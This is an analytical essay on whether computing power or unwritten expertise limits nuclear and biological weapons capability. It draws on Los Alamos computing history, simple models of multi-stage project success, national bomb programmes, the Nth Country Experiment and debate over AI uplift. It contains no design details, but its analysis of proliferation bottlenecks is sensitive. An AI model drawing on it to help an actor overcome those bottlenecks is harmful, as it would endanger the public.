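# Whether Computing Power or Tacit Expertise Limits Dangerous Technical Capability

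## What it means for a resource to be the binding constraint

Governments treat a few technologies as security problems because of the harm they can do: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, some kinds of cyberattack and, more recently, AI systems that might help with any of these. Most people and states lack such capabilities, and analysts disagree about why. Some point to computing power, which is expensive, easy to count and supplied by a small number of firms. Others point to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its owners have never written down and perhaps could not. Materials and organisation are other possible limits. The answer affects which controls are worth imposing, since a limit on computers does little against someone who already has more computing power than the job needs.

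Few states have built a nuclear weapon, and no private group has, although a modern phone can calculate far faster than the whole laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The designers at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico, used mechanical desk calculators and, from April 1944, IBM punched-card machines. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) traces the history of the punched-card machines. Even if a thousand people there had each done one operation every second, day and night, for two years, they would have done only about 63 billion operations. Apple (2023) rates the AI processor in one of its phones at nearly 17 trillion operations per second, so the phone would match that total in about four thousandths of a second. The phone's operations are less precise, but not by enough to close a gap of this size.

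Few countries have nuclear weapons partly because few have tried to build them. According to an essay from the Cato Institute, dozens of technologically capable countries considered nuclear arsenals and very few went ahead, although forecasters in 1958 expected the number of nuclear powers to rise rapidly by the mid-1960s. The small number of nuclear states is therefore weak evidence of a technical barrier. The question of which resource is the binding constraint concerns actors who have already decided to try.

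### Recipes and substitutes

The binding constraint is the input whose increase would most raise an actor's chance of success, given what the actor already has. A technology therefore has a binding constraint only relative to a particular actor trying to build it.

The simplest model of production is a recipe. Measure each input in the amount that one finished product requires, and call the amounts x₁, x₂ and so on. Then:

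output = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If a project has enough computing power for 1,000 products, enough material for two and enough skilled labour for half of one, its output is half a product. Doubling the computing power or the material changes nothing, but doubling the skilled labour doubles output. Once there is enough skilled labour for more than two products, material becomes the binding constraint instead, even though its supply hasn't changed.

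This explains most of the puzzle about the phone. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) calls the wartime computing effort an essential component of the success of Trinity, the first nuclear test. But an essential input no longer holds anyone back once everyone has plenty of it.

Some inputs can replace one another, and for those the better model is a sum:

output = a·x₁ + b·x₂

Here a and b are the amounts that one unit of each input contributes. A project can do without either input if it has enough of the other. Arithmetic at Los Alamos was roughly like this, since punched-card machines could do the same sums as people with desk calculators. Economists describe the range between the two models with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for a strict recipe and infinite for perfect substitutes.

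That number can change over time. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a standard method for copying DNA. In its early years, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so a new user now needs training on the machine instead. Much of the current argument about AI is about the same number, in this case how far a model's advice can replace a trained person, and at which tasks.

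### Ten stages in a row

Neither model captures the fact that difficult projects usually consist of steps, any of which can fail. If a project has n stages, and pᵢ is the chance of getting through stage i once the earlier ones are done, then the chance of finishing is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a project has ten stages and the team has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each, the chance of completing all ten is P = 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A team that is fairly good at every stage therefore fails about nine times in ten. Making one stage certain to succeed raises P only to about 0.13, while raising all ten stages to 0.9 brings it to about 0.35.

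A small improvement at stage i raises the overall probability of success, P, in proportion to the product of all the other stages' probabilities, which is P/pᵢ. For a given actor, the improvement therefore helps most at the weakest stage, and the same improvement helps an actor far more if they are strong at every other stage.

The table illustrates this with three invented actors, each with a 0.5 chance of success at the design stage. The state has a 0.95 chance at each of the other nine stages, and the individual has a 0.3 chance at each. The small group has a 0.1 chance of obtaining materials and a 0.6 chance at each of the remaining eight stages.

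| Actor | Chance of finishing | If design becomes certain | If the weakest other stage becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 32% | 63% | 33% |
| Small group | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.84% |
| Individual | 1 in 102,000 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

Design is the binding constraint for the state, and materials are for the group. The individual has no single bottleneck, because even perfect help at one stage leaves the odds tiny, and only something that improved most stages together would raise them much. Perfect design help doubles the chance of success for all three, but it adds 32 percentage points for the state and about a thousandth of one point for the individual. A fair amount of disagreement seems to arise because one side quotes the ratio ("this tool doubles the risk") while the other is thinking of the absolute number.

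The model leaves out at least two important factors. First, a project may be able to retry a failed stage. If it can retry each stage once, its chance of passing a stage rises from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and its chance of finishing ten stages rises from 0.11 to 0.66. Retrying requires time, money and spare material, which states tend to have more of than anyone else. Second, groups that are good at one stage tend to be good at the others. If half of all groups pass every stage and the other half have a 0.6 chance of passing each one, the average at every stage is still 0.8, but about half of the groups finish, compared with the 11% predicted by multiplying the averages.

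Small errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of ten stages has a 0.7 chance of success, the overall chance is 0.03. At 0.9 per stage it is 0.35, about twelve times higher, yet most experts would struggle to tell whether 0.7 or 0.9 was the better guess. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found published estimates of the yearly probability of a nuclear terrorist attack ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. They conclude that numerical estimates of this risk mislead, and that models are better used to find out where analysts disagree. The figures in the table are useful only for that purpose. They show how the constraint can change from one actor to another and don't estimate any actor's chances.

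### Three uses of computing power

Compute means computing resources. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the measure of the total computation a finished job used.

Simulating physics is the oldest of the uses relevant here. A program takes equations, properties of materials and starting conditions, and calculates what follows from them. This saves arithmetic and sometimes experiments. The result may well surprise the user, but the user has to supply the equations and judge whether to trust the answer. Archer treats the Los Alamos computing facility as comprising the machines, the numerical methods, and the staff who set up the problems and interpreted the solutions. Simulations still had to be checked against experiments after computers improved. Dennis, citing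 scholars who studied the weapons laboratories, reports that 10 to 30 percent of all US nuclear tests served to check the predictions of simulation codes.

Training and running an AI model, unlike running a simulation, can supply knowledge that the user never had. To train a model, developers run a learning algorithm over large amounts of data, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. The total number of operations this takes is the training compute. Running the finished model on a task takes further operations, called the inference compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes deployed systems as solving tasks with the "knowledge and skills they learned during training". Training stores this knowledge in the parameters, and running the model makes it available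 to the user.

Training AI models also takes far more computation than the wartime calculations did. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, estimates that training AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, and that models like GPT-4 took about a hundred times as many. The phone that could redo the wartime arithmetic in milliseconds, at 17 trillion operations per second, would need up to 186 years to train AlphaFold 2 and many thousands of years to train a model like GPT-4, even if it had enough memory, which it does not. A shortage of compute is therefore a good explanation of why almost nobody can train a leading AI model, but a poor explanation of why someone cannot repeat the calculations of 1945.

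Sastry and colleagues note that a single training run takes far more compute than a single inference, although inference accounts for most AI computing overall because so many people use the models. A model's developer and its users can therefore face quite different constraints.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is what people can pass on in words, formulas, drawings or files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could write down; people learn it by practice or from someone who has it. The term comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell".

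Early cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for physics experiments, illustrate the difference. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on their design. But according to Dennis, builders elsewhere often failed without one of Lawrence's students, and the physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure he got the cyclotron he wanted in Washington.

In that story the missing knowledge sits in one person, and an employer can hire it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that this is only one of its forms. She distinguishes:

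- Personal knowledge, which an individual builds up over years of practice. Some of it is unconscious, so the person may not know which of their habits make an experiment work.
- Communal knowledge, which a team creates by working together and no member fully holds. If the team breaks up, the members keep their own skills and the communal part tends to disappear.
- Organisational knowledge, which lies in a workplace's routines, ways of reasoning and division of labour. These can help people learn from one another or get in the way.

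In the staged model, hiring an expert may fix one stage but does much less for the handover between stages, where a product that satisfied one group has to work for the next group in a different building with different equipment. Someone working alone has no team knowledge to lose, but also has nobody to share ten different specialities with.

How much a lack of tacit knowledge limits a programme depends partly on time. The people who built the first atomic bombs had no tacit knowledge of bomb-building, since nobody did. They acquired it on the job, drawing on what they already knew from physics, chemistry and even amateur radio. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a programme, but will cause more early failures, raise costs and delay the result. This conclusion fits a state that can make repeated attempts better than it fits a covert group because, as Ben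 Ouagrham-Gormley observes, covert groups usually begin with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that hinder learning.

### Materials, organisation and the four positions

Building a nuclear weapon takes more than knowledge and compute. Dennis lists computational power as one prerequisite alongside enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. Materials are like an ingredient in a recipe, because without them output is zero, whatever the builders know. Organisation is harder to classify. It is not really an ingredient, since it raises or lowers the odds of success at nearly every stage, and it also determines whether anyone learns from a failure.

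Four positions recur in the debate:

- Compute is the best lever. Sastry and colleagues argue this for AI, on the grounds that authorities can detect chips, deny access to them and count them, and that few companies can make them.
- Tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds this for biological weapons, together with the difficulty of integrating the stages of a programme.
- That barrier is overrated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments which rely on it may create a false sense of security.
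- AI turns compute into expertise, so that the two no longer come apart. This is more a line of reasoning than a school, and its main premise is the one already quoted from Sastry and colleagues, that models acquire knowledge and skills in training.

The first two claims are compatible, because the "best lever" depends on what a government can control and the "main barrier" on what an actor lacks. Chips might be easy to control and still have little to do with why a given group fails. Heim and colleagues accept a version of this limit when they say that compute may be the wrong tool for controlling specialised models that are dangerous but need little of it.

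The second and third positions do conflict over what happens when someone puts know-how into words. Brent and McKelvey think that language models can describe the elements of success in technical projects well enough to guide a motivated user. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that step-by-step instructions from a model are still explicit knowledge, and that a novice cannot spot the errors in them or adapt them to local conditions. The answer depends on how much tacit knowledge can be written down, which probably differs from task to task, and on whether people actually do better with AI help, so definitions alone cannot settle it.

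The fourth position needs a qualification even if its premise is right, because compute does not become expertise by itself. Sastry and colleagues list human capital among the inputs to AI development, since skilled people have to produce the data, algorithms and chips and then run the training. But a developer has to build expertise into a model only once. Someone who obtains a copy needs only the compute to run it, so a shortage that binds every would-be developer may not bind users.

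## The computing behind the first atomic bombs, set against a modern graphics card

The earlier figure of 63 billion operations for wartime Los Alamos was a deliberately excessive upper limit. Historians know enough about the laboratory's equipment and working hours to allow a closer estimate of tens of millions. They also know that a shortage of machines was only part of what slowed the calculations.

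### People, desk calculators and punched cards

In 1943 a "computer" was usually a person. That spring the laboratory's theorists set up a hand-computing group of about a dozen volunteers, many of them scientists' wives, and gave them electromechanical desk calculators. The group grew to about 20 members by the end of the summer and eventually to 25, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps. According to Lewis, that made it the largest group in the Theoretical Division.

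Mary Frankel, the group's first supervisor, turned each physics problem into a sheet of simple instructions, such as where to find two numbers, where to write their sum, and what to divide it by. Five or six people worked on different parts of a problem at once, and most problems took between part of a day and a few days. The group ran its more important calculations twice to catch typing errors and faulty calculators.

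By late 1943 the group was struggling with one class of problem, and the site had little housing for extra staff. Dana Mitchell, who handled the laboratory's procurement, had seen astronomers at Columbia University calculate with IBM accounting machines and suggested buying some. The machines arrived on 4 April 1944. Archer lists three IBM 601 multiplying punches, with a fourth by November, along with machines that added numbers and sorted, merged and copied cards. A 601 read two numbers of up to eight digits from a card and punched their product onto the same card (da Cruz, 2001, *The IBM 601 Multiplying Punch*). Operators set which columns it read by plugging wires into a removable board.

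Even averaging two numbers took 11 operations on three machines in a program that Archer works through, and people had to carry the cards between the machines. A standard 601 could not divide, so the program multiplied by 0.5. In the main simulations, a deck of cards held the state of the whole problem at one moment. Operators took the deck through about a dozen machine steps to move the simulation forward by one small interval of time, then began again with the new deck.

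Shortly after the machines arrived, the physicist Richard Feynman organised a race between them and the hand-computing group. The two sides were nearly level for two days, until the people tired and the machines pulled ahead. Herb Grosch, who worked at IBM's laboratory at Columbia, thought the 601 was only about five times faster than a desk calculator at solving sets of equations, according to Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 604 Electronic Calculating Punch*. At that ratio, three 601s could do the work of about 15 people, and the group had more than that, which makes the close race less surprising. The machines' advantage was that they could keep running, and the laboratory ran them in three shifts, 24 hours a day, six days a week.

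### An estimate of the wartime arithmetic

How long would a modern graphics card need for all the multiplications that the punched-card machines could have done before the first nuclear test? The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Each 601 did 600 multiplications an hour, or one every six seconds. This is a commonly quoted speed for the machine.
- Four of them ran throughout, although the laboratory had only three at first.
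- They ran around the clock, six days a week, from 4 April 1944 to the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. That is about 67 weeks, or 9,600 hours.
- They never broke down, stood idle or repeated a calculation. In reality they did all three.
- The graphics card does 50 trillion multiplications per second. This is roughly the peak for Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, which has 21,760 processing units running at about 2.4 billion cycles per second.

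Estimated total: 600 × 4 × 9,600 ≈ 23 million multiplications

Estimated time on the card: 23 million ÷ 50 trillion per second ≈ 0.5 microseconds

More generous assumptions barely change the result. From November 1944, three of the machines could multiply three numbers together in one pass, which amounts to two multiplications. If all four had done so from the start, and 25 people with desk calculators had also worked eight hours a day, six days a week, each at a fifth of a 601's speed, the total would rise to about 56 million multiplications and the card's time to 1.1 microseconds (millionths of a second).

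The two kinds of operation are not quite equivalent, because a 601 handled eight decimal digits and the card's fast mode keeps about seven. The card's more precise mode is 64 times slower, which would raise the first estimate to about 30 microseconds.

A larger difference is that the peak rate assumes tens of thousands of independent multiplications ready to run at once, with the numbers already on the chip. A simulation that moves forward in time must finish each step before starting the next, and the wartime problems were probably too small to keep the whole card busy. A real run might take thousands of times longer than the estimate, but that would still be only a few thousandths of a second. Storage would be no obstacle either. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020), 62,000 punched cards hold about as much data as one phone photo.

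Besides multiplying numbers on the punched-card machines, the operators found and corrected errors as they went, and passed the most awkward parts of each simulation to the hand-computing group. A modern program could do these jobs, but someone would have to know that they were needed.

Laboratories with faster computers attempt harder calculations. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978) reports that a type of weapons calculation that took several months on punched cards took a few hours on the machines of the 1970s, a speedup of roughly a thousand. Over about the same period, the laboratory's computing speed grew by a factor of between a hundred million and a billion. Most of the extra speed presumably went into more detailed calculations, and Archer notes that Los Alamos still buys some of the world's largest supercomputers for the same kind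 of problem. Repeating the arithmetic of 1945 is therefore a much smaller task than matching a present-day weapons laboratory.

A lack of computing power is therefore no longer a barrier to designing a bomb, but this doesn't mean computing power was ever enough. The estimate leaves out the equations, the measurements that went into them and the people who could judge the results.

### Three times the output from the same machines

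The wartime machines had spare capacity for much of the time. Archer reports that the punched-card group went from completing less than one simulation a month to 12 in the four months from April to July 1945. This increase came months after the last known change to the main equipment, the arrival of the improved multipliers in November 1944.

Most of the operators were soldiers with technical backgrounds. None had used punched-card machines before, and because of secrecy nobody had told them what the calculations were for. Feynman thought this secrecy was a large part of why the work was so slow, and he got permission from the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, to tell them. The operators then began to invent improvements.

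The most important one concerned idle machines. When only one problem was in the room, most of the equipment stood waiting while its cards were somewhere else. The operators gave each problem its own colour of card and ran two or three at once, out of phase with one another. The surviving numbers fit this account fairly well. Lewis says that the time for a problem fell to about three weeks, or 0.7 months. If the group was finishing three problems a month, the average number in progress was:

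3 per month × 0.7 months ≈ 2

Only part of the improvement came from the changes of spring 1945. Lewis says the first problem took three months, so the fall to three weeks looks like a fourfold gain in speed on each problem, with a further gain from running several together. But Lewis also counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944, or nearly one a month. The group must already have become much faster through practice, and the new multipliers may have helped in the last weeks of the year. The spring changes therefore have to explain only the rise from about 0.9 problems a month to three.

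The date of Feynman's talk is uncertain too. Archer places it "probably" in April 1945, because the group had completed no simulations in March. Lewis describes it straight after the slow first problem of 1944, which suggests an earlier date. Feynman had also replaced Stanley Frankel, a founder of the operation, as overseer of the calculations in January 1945, and the deadline for the test was approaching. With so much changing at once, it is hard to say how much it helped that the operators knew what they were working on. It is easier to believe that the coloured cards helped, because the way they saved time is obvious.

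At that point, the main limit on the computing effort was how people organised the work. A fifth multiplying punch, delivered in March 1945, would mostly have sat idle waiting for cards. The remedy cost almost nothing, but it required operators who understood the process well enough to redesign it and a manager willing to relax a security rule.

Skilled staff had been scarcer than hardware from the beginning. By 1943, according to Archer, IBM was leasing out about 2,000 type-601 multipliers, mostly for business use. Very few people knew how to do science with them. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician with six months' training on IBM equipment, was the only person at Los Alamos who had formally learned to operate it. She designed the wiring for the simulations, and she trained and supervised about 20 operators. She was there partly by luck, because the job she came for in February 1944 no longer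 existed when she arrived.

Even without her experience, able physicists could evidently learn a lot from documents. The astronomer Wallace Eckert had published a book on scientific punched-card methods in 1940, and Frankel taught himself to program the machines. IBM could not send an installation crew to a secret site, so Frankel, Feynman and their colleague Eldred Nelson assembled the equipment from wiring diagrams. An IBM technician whom the Army had drafted arrived a few days later and found that it needed only minor adjustments. An experienced programmer still saved them time, which was the laboratory's scarcest resource. The first simulation began about a week after delivery.

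### Approximation as a substitute for computing

Physicists could also save computing by working out which parts of a calculation they could leave out. Heat passing through a large flat wall is an example unrelated to weapons. Tracking the temperature at 100 points in each of three directions means updating a million points at every step. A physicist who notices that the temperature depends only on depth inside the wall needs just 100 points, which cuts the work by a factor of 10,000.

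The physicist's simplification brought a bigger gain than the best new hardware of the period. ENIAC, the electronic computer completed at the end of 1945, could do in 30 seconds a calculation that took a person 20 hours, which made it 2,400 times faster. The simplification was also available immediately to anyone who could see that it was safe.

Lewis cites the historian Lillian Hoddeson and her co-authors, who argue that skill at approximation was a key reason the laboratory finished so quickly. Several episodes support this view. Supervisors told the hand-computing group how many digits to keep in each calculation, to avoid wasting time on unneeded precision. The theorists designed the punched-card method so that small errors would not spoil the result, so operators could ignore mistakes in the last few digits and correct only the larger ones. The hand-computing group could not solve one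 class of problems in late 1943, but these became manageable in the summer of 1944, when the theorists put them into a form suited to desk calculators.

According to Archer, one IBM computing effort for Los Alamos eventually stopped because it was slower than analytical methods, in which a physicist works towards a solution with algebra instead of stepping through it numerically. Los Alamos needed more computing capacity by late 1944 and turned to IBM, which set up a laboratory at Columbia in May 1945 to help. The laboratory's staff completed two time steps a day on one set of equations and mailed the results to New Mexico.

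Fast computers have made some of this skill unnecessary. Someone whose computer can update a million points in an instant does not have to notice that 100 would do. But checking a result still takes judgement. Lazarus and colleagues recall a rule that people should estimate an answer before computing it, which they name after J. Carson Mark, a former head of the Theoretical Division. Flaws in complicated models are almost impossible to eliminate, so a user with no idea of what the answer should be has little chance of spotting a wrong one, however fast the hardware is.

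### Why the calculations mattered, and what else the project needed

Although arithmetic was a small part of the problem, the laboratory worked its computers day and night. The Department of Energy's *Computers*, a page of its history of the Manhattan Project, explains that materials and scientific staff were too scarce for extensive experiments. Calculation was the only way to check central parts of the designs before Trinity. It became more valuable as material became scarcer, because it could replace experiments that the laboratory could not run.

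Calculations also guided decisions about the material. In 1942, before Los Alamos existed, a small group at Berkeley with desk calculators concluded that a bomb would need up to six times as much material as some earlier estimates had suggested. Lewis says that their report informed decisions about production and whether to go ahead at all. An error of that size could have left the project with plants far too small. Later, the punched-card simulations helped the laboratory drop one design and choose another.

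The punched-card machines were essential, but people with desk calculators could in principle have replaced them. If Grosch's ratio of five people to one machine held at Los Alamos, replacing four 601s around the clock would have taken 20 people on each of three shifts, or 60 in all. The laboratory would have had trouble housing them, but a wartime government could have trained them. There was no comparable substitute for uranium or plutonium. As late as 1944 the project expected to have enough uranium for only one bomb by the following summer.

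The computing groups were also small compared with the rest of the project. The laboratory's early leaders thought they would need about 300 research and support staff. By the end of the war, some 7,000 people, including families, were living and working at Los Alamos. The hand-computing group and the punched-card operators together numbered about 45, although many theorists and experimenters also spent time preparing problems for them or using the results.

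Los Alamos accounted for only a few percent of the Manhattan Project's spending. Roughly four-fifths went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced the enriched uranium and plutonium. A modern graphics card in 1944 would have spared the theorists months of waiting and let them compare many more designs, but the project would still have had to build and run those plants.

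## What later nuclear programmes show about written and unwritten knowledge

Countries that built atomic bombs after 1945 already knew that a bomb would work, and some had an account of how the Americans had made theirs. Wartime Los Alamos had neither advantage, yet all of the later programmes seem to have taken longer.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, think that tacit knowledge is part of the reason. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, the world would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have uninvented the bomb. A country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to redo much of the original work, even if it had the old drawings. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

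MacKenzie and Spinardi start with how badly the first designers misjudged the task. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once the material existed. The laboratory far outgrew its planned staff, and most of the unexpected work was engineering. This is fairly weak evidence for tacit knowledge, since the physicists might have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers could have written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that possibility but think the history points the other way.

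### Designers' judgement and computer codes

Their second body of evidence is interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, mainly how designers work and what they rely on.

By the 1980s designers relied heavily on simulation programs, which they called codes. A modern American code ran to between 100,000 and a million lines, and the laboratories had always had the fastest computers in the world. The designers nevertheless insisted the codes were approximations. One estimated that they accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50 percent. Designers needed what they called judgement to know which results to trust. They learned it by working beside senior colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. One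 designer had tried to put it all into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

A new designer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. Few people reached that level. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about 70.

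The interviewees also remembered a voluntary moratorium on testing, which the United States began in 1958 and which lasted three years. During that time, laboratory staff came to rely on the codes more and to trust them more, especially as some of the older designers left. After the moratorium, a test showed that the codes had severely underestimated one effect of ageing, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. The designers had evidently grown more confident in the codes without the codes becoming more accurate on this point.

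These witnesses had an interest in saying that only experienced people with access to tests can look after nuclear weapons, because that claim supports keeping the designers employed and opposing a test ban. Spinardi (1998) later argued more generally, in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, that people's views about what this expertise contains tend to follow their interests. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and the computing specialists did not claim that codes were enough, although they had the most to gain from saying so.

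A more serious limitation is that nearly all of the interviewees had worked on compact, advanced weapons with small margins for error. A first bomb can be larger and cruder, so it is less clear that building one requires judgement. The history of other countries' first bombs is better evidence on that question.

### Copying a bomb from a description

The table shows the five best-documented programmes, using MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates.

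| Programme | Began | First test | Years | Information about an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A diagram and description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Its own scientists' experience of Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | Shredded but legible papers left by Soviet advisers |

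The Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying the American bomb was safer than using his own team's design. He asked for 70 staff and had to justify the number, but ended up needing many times that. He later said his colleagues "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". Khariton had an obvious reason to credit Soviet scientists over spies, but the growth in his staff supports his account.

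Britain had sent more than 20 scientists to Los Alamos, and they helped to write a working manual from memory. They could describe the finished bomb clearly but knew much less about how to make it, because between them they had not worked on every part. A 1944 plan envisaged fewer than 400 staff for all British atomic research. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons, and the bomb Britain tested that year differed from the one it had set out to copy.

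The British therefore had more of the relevant tacit knowledge than the Soviet team, but took a year longer. If tacit knowledge were the main constraint, the British should have been faster. MacKenzie and Spinardi point to differences in resources. Stalin gave his programme the highest priority, they note, while other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs).

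The biggest problem with this evidence is that the totals don't separate the time spent on design from the time spent producing that material. Each country in the table had to build an industry to make it, so the totals may reflect the difficulty of building reactors more than the difficulty of learning unwritten skills. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long design alone takes.

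The early history of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, comes closest to separating the effects of written and unwritten knowledge. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to the national stock of fissile material and to everything that Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, failed, and the first left its tower standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955. However, it had deliberately tried designs unlike those of Los Alamos, so the failures may have been due as much to ambition as to inexperience. The first tests in the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge as evidence against a strong version of their view.

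Pakistan may be a better test. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan a detailed, proven design, and that Pakistan still took several years to master it. Dennis, relying on press reports, writes that in 1982 China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but thinks that the design and uranium had little effect on the programme's speed. If the reports are right, Pakistan still needed time to learn even with this help, though nobody knows how long it would have taken without it.

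Hydrogen bombs followed a different pattern. The United States took seven years between its first atomic and first thermonuclear tests. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, and only France, at eight, was slower. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for later steps. By those later steps, each country also had its own experienced team.

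### Iraq's computers

By the 1980s a government could buy much of the equipment that Los Alamos had to invent. MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to test whether being able to buy this equipment removed the need for tacit knowledge. The Iraqi programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money and a fairly large technical workforce. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant software, had ample computing power and bought a good deal of specialised equipment from Western companies.

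By 1991 Iraq's weapons designers had produced at least five designs. An American weapons designer who assessed them called them all primitive, though each improved on the last, and none was final. Inspectors and analysts disagreed about how close Iraq was to a bomb, but a shortage of skilled people had held back both the design and the production of material. More computing power would have made little difference. The benefit of having better designers is harder to judge, because Iraq had too little fissile material for even one bomb. Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed the programme towards the harder task of enriching uranium.

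### The uninvention thesis and its qualifications

If all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for, say, two generations, the textbooks and drawings would outlast the people who knew how to use them. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect that rebuilding an arsenal would then be slow and laborious, perhaps slow enough for other countries to detect the attempt before it succeeded. They compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process down without necessarily stopping it.

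They qualify the thesis in three ways. First, everyone would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, and a team that knows a problem has a solution won't mistake its early failures for proof that the task is hopeless. Second, some of the relevant skill also exists in civilian nuclear power and conventional military work, so stopping weapons design would not eliminate it. Third, a country might be able to build a crude weapon without repeating the elaborate programmes of the past. They say in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), that nothing in their research rules this out, and that South Africa's programme took some short cuts of this kind.

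With these qualifications, uninvention means roughly that an abandoned arsenal would be hard to rebuild. This is compatible with the usual claim that humanity cannot forget the bomb, because that claim is about explicit knowledge. An analyst named Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, accepts that the knowledge may be impossible to erase, but thinks a country returning to weapons design after a long absence could find it "terribly hard to re-learn". *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, which also involves changing its materials, its institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons.

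### Three physicists and a library

The Nth Country Experiment seems at first to contradict this. In the spring of 1964, four countries had nuclear weapons, China was about to become the fifth, and American officials wanted to know how many more could follow. Livermore recruited three physicists with recent doctorates and no knowledge of weapons design to design a bomb from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the aim was a "credible weapon design" that would give a small country significant influence abroad.

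The three worked part-time for three years, using a university library and punched-card computer models, and submitted their design in 1967. They had to brief officials at a series of government agencies and laboratories before a Livermore weapons designer told them that their bomb would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

Nautilus goes too far in concluding that fissile material was the limiting factor and scientific know-how was not. The experiment tested whether capable physicists could produce a plausible design on paper, and it appears they could. Nobody had to produce the material, manufacture the parts, assemble them or test the result, and the Soviet and British teams reported most of their difficulties at those stages.

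Even at the design stage, the physicists had help that a new nuclear state would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they could describe it in writing, and experienced designers would calculate the outcome and send it back through an intermediary. The physicists therefore didn't have to build equipment or get an experiment to run properly, which usually takes a good deal of tacit knowledge. They also depended on the laboratory to tell them whether the finished design was any good.

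The experiment does weaken one part of the case for tacit knowledge. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needs five to ten years to learn the job, yet three physicists new to the work produced a basic design in three years, part-time, without working alongside an expert. The long apprenticeship therefore seems to be needed for advanced weapons, and perhaps for certifying that they will work. One of the physicists also said their big advantage over the wartime designers was knowing that a bomb could work, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's first qualification.

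### Where states find skilled people

Hiring foreign experts is one way to get tacit knowledge, but successful nuclear states almost never give foreigners a significant part of the work, according to Carrigan (2007) in *Learning to build the bomb*, an article in *Physics Today*. They educate their own scientists, send some of them abroad for training, often in civilian nuclear energy, and then bring them home. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes to keep Soviet weapons scientists employed at home, for fear that other governments would recruit them. Carrigan reports that the mass exodus to those governments never happened.

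South Africa is her main example. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while Western governments were watching for Russian experts going to Iran. Dennis cites later reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised technology. Carrigan's "almost never" allows for such a case, but the case suggests that a single foreign expert can still help fill a particular gap.

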